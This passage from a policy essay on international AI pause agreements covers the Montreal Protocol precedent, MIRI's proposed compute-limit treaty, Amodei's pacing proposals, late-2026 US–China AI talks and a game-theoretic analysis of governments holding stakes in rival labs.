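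ICI also invested in substitutes. In March 1989 the Community's environment ministers, including France's, agreed to end CFC production by the end of the century. The companies and the governments behind them changed their positions as the evidence grew and as they saw a way to keep making money. Three companies are too few to rule out a small effect of ownership, but having a private champion was enough to make Britain resist CFC controls.

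The Montreal Protocol made one concession to a state-run economy by letting the Soviet Union finish factories that were already in its five-year plan and count their output towards its limit. Other countries received money. In 1999, for example, the treaty's fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, and China had closed nearly all of them by July 2007. Such a fund can compensate the losers from an agreement whether or not the state owns them.

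### Proposals for an AI agreement

Researchers with different aims could agree on a pause but disagree about what it should stop. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects artificial superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades, with the main decisions made by a council whose first members would be the United States and China.

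The proposed treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes a systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Even DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, used about four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would have to run continuously for roughly two to five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations.

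The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. After three years a lab could reach the same result with a twenty-seventh of the computing, so limits on chips would constrain it much less. The members would check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, of whom perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills.

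Scher and colleagues assume that, without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, possibly in partnership with a government. They think large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but they list covert state-backed projects inside member countries as one way the agreement could fail. The inspections they propose would track chips and researchers regardless of who owned the lab. State ownership would therefore leave the inspectors' task much the same, but it would give the inspected government more reason to obstruct them.

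By one estimate, stopping only one country's labs would achieve little, because the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. Senator Sanders's commission could use its votes to halt every large American lab, but it would need a foreign partner to gain much more than six months.

A pause would not necessarily ruin the labs, because the draft agreement would let people keep using existing AI models. Companies could keep selling those models while spending far less on training. American cigarette companies similarly saved a lot on advertising after Congress's ban on television and radio cigarette commercials took effect in 1971. But investors value AI labs mostly for the future models they hope for, so a government concerned with the share price would resist a pause that one wanting dividends might accept.

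Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed, would leave more to the companies. It calls for independent evaluators inside the labs, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. According to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Amodei has since proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. His plan assumes private managers will continue to run the labs, within limits set by law.

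Amodei and Altman both say their companies have slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman says this put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Outsiders cannot easily check how much either company slowed, but if the claims are true, two private labs slowed down without a government shareholder telling them to.

### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a first exchange in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments described the next exchange differently. The White House promised one "by November"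 on what it calls super intelligence, while Beijing promised one "in November" on AI, according to the statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China would share testing methods, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, the two governments had still not announced who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

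Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, and that US-Chinese competition over AI would not affect this agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the meeting mentioned the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

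TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reported that Trump also said he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms. But on the same trip he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported that the next round of AI talks would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did. In early December The Free Press Journal, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

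Senior Chinese AI figures had just rejected the American executives' calls to slow down. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI and directs the publicly funded Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, wanted the pace of development to depend on evidence and market forces, though he supported compulsory reporting of incidents. Gao's position might reflect his role at a state laboratory, but Trump is just as opposed to slowing down, and his government owns no frontier developer.

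An incident channel between governments would depend on information from the labs. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both countries would first need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. A law requiring this would cover every lab, while state shareholdings would give only patchy access to the information, since the Chinese state directly owns less than 1% of DeepSeek and the US federal government owns none of the American labs.

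Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the relationship could support much more than the September agreement. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, both governments in the repeated game would expect to gain a lot by cheating. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

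American ownership could complicate these talks. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side, and in June he favoured using AI shares to seed the Trump Accounts for children. If the Treasury also managed those shares, it would be negotiating limits on companies whose value it was supposed to protect, as Japan's finance ministry did with tobacco.

### Stakes in each other's labs

Rival governments could try to align their interests by buying shares in each other's labs. Such cross-holdings make a race less dangerous in the precipice model. They also reduce the reward for breaking a pause, because a government that breaks it loses money on its shares in its rival's lab.

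Suppose a complying state receives nothing in the period when the other cheats, and each state gives the other 20% of what it receives. The cheating state then keeps 80% of 5, or 4, and gets nothing from the complying state. The payoffs from a joint pause and an open race stay the same, because both states hand over equal amounts. The minimum patience needed to sustain the pause falls from 0.50 to 0.33, the same improvement as in the inspection example.

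Shares in a company would achieve much less. If the lab accounted for a fifth of what a state hoped to gain from AI, a 20% holding would transfer about 4% of the total, and the threshold would fall only to 0.47. Much of the rest is military power and prestige, which governments cannot sell shares in.

The shares would also stop serving as a guarantee just when a government needed one. A state that broke the agreement could freeze its rival's shares the same day, much as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022. The rival could then freeze the first state's shares, leaving each state with its own lab and no financial reason to care about the other's. Gulf investors in American labs face less of this risk because their governments are not racing against Washington.

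Security rules would probably prevent the purchases anyway. The United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI developers since January 2025 and can block Chinese purchases of American companies. Neither government would want the other to get the information that shareholders receive about its best lab. Non-voting shares with no special access would be easier to accept, but they would not help either side detect cheating.

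Even if each government held a large and secure stake in the other's lab, this would align their interests only with each other. Both would profit if both labs grew, so they would have less reason to fear losing the race but a shared reason to end the pause early. People in other countries would still bear part of the risk.

A deposit with a neutral country would avoid some of these problems. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that companies can make promises believable by giving each other something they would lose by breaking them, much as kings once exchanged hostages. If each state lost a deposit worth 1 in the period when it cheated, d would fall from 5 to 4 in the starting case and the threshold would fall to 0.33, without any exchange of shares. But the neutral country would need convincing proof of cheating before it kept the money. The Airbus–Boeing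 truce has been easier to police because governments cannot charge tariffs secretly.
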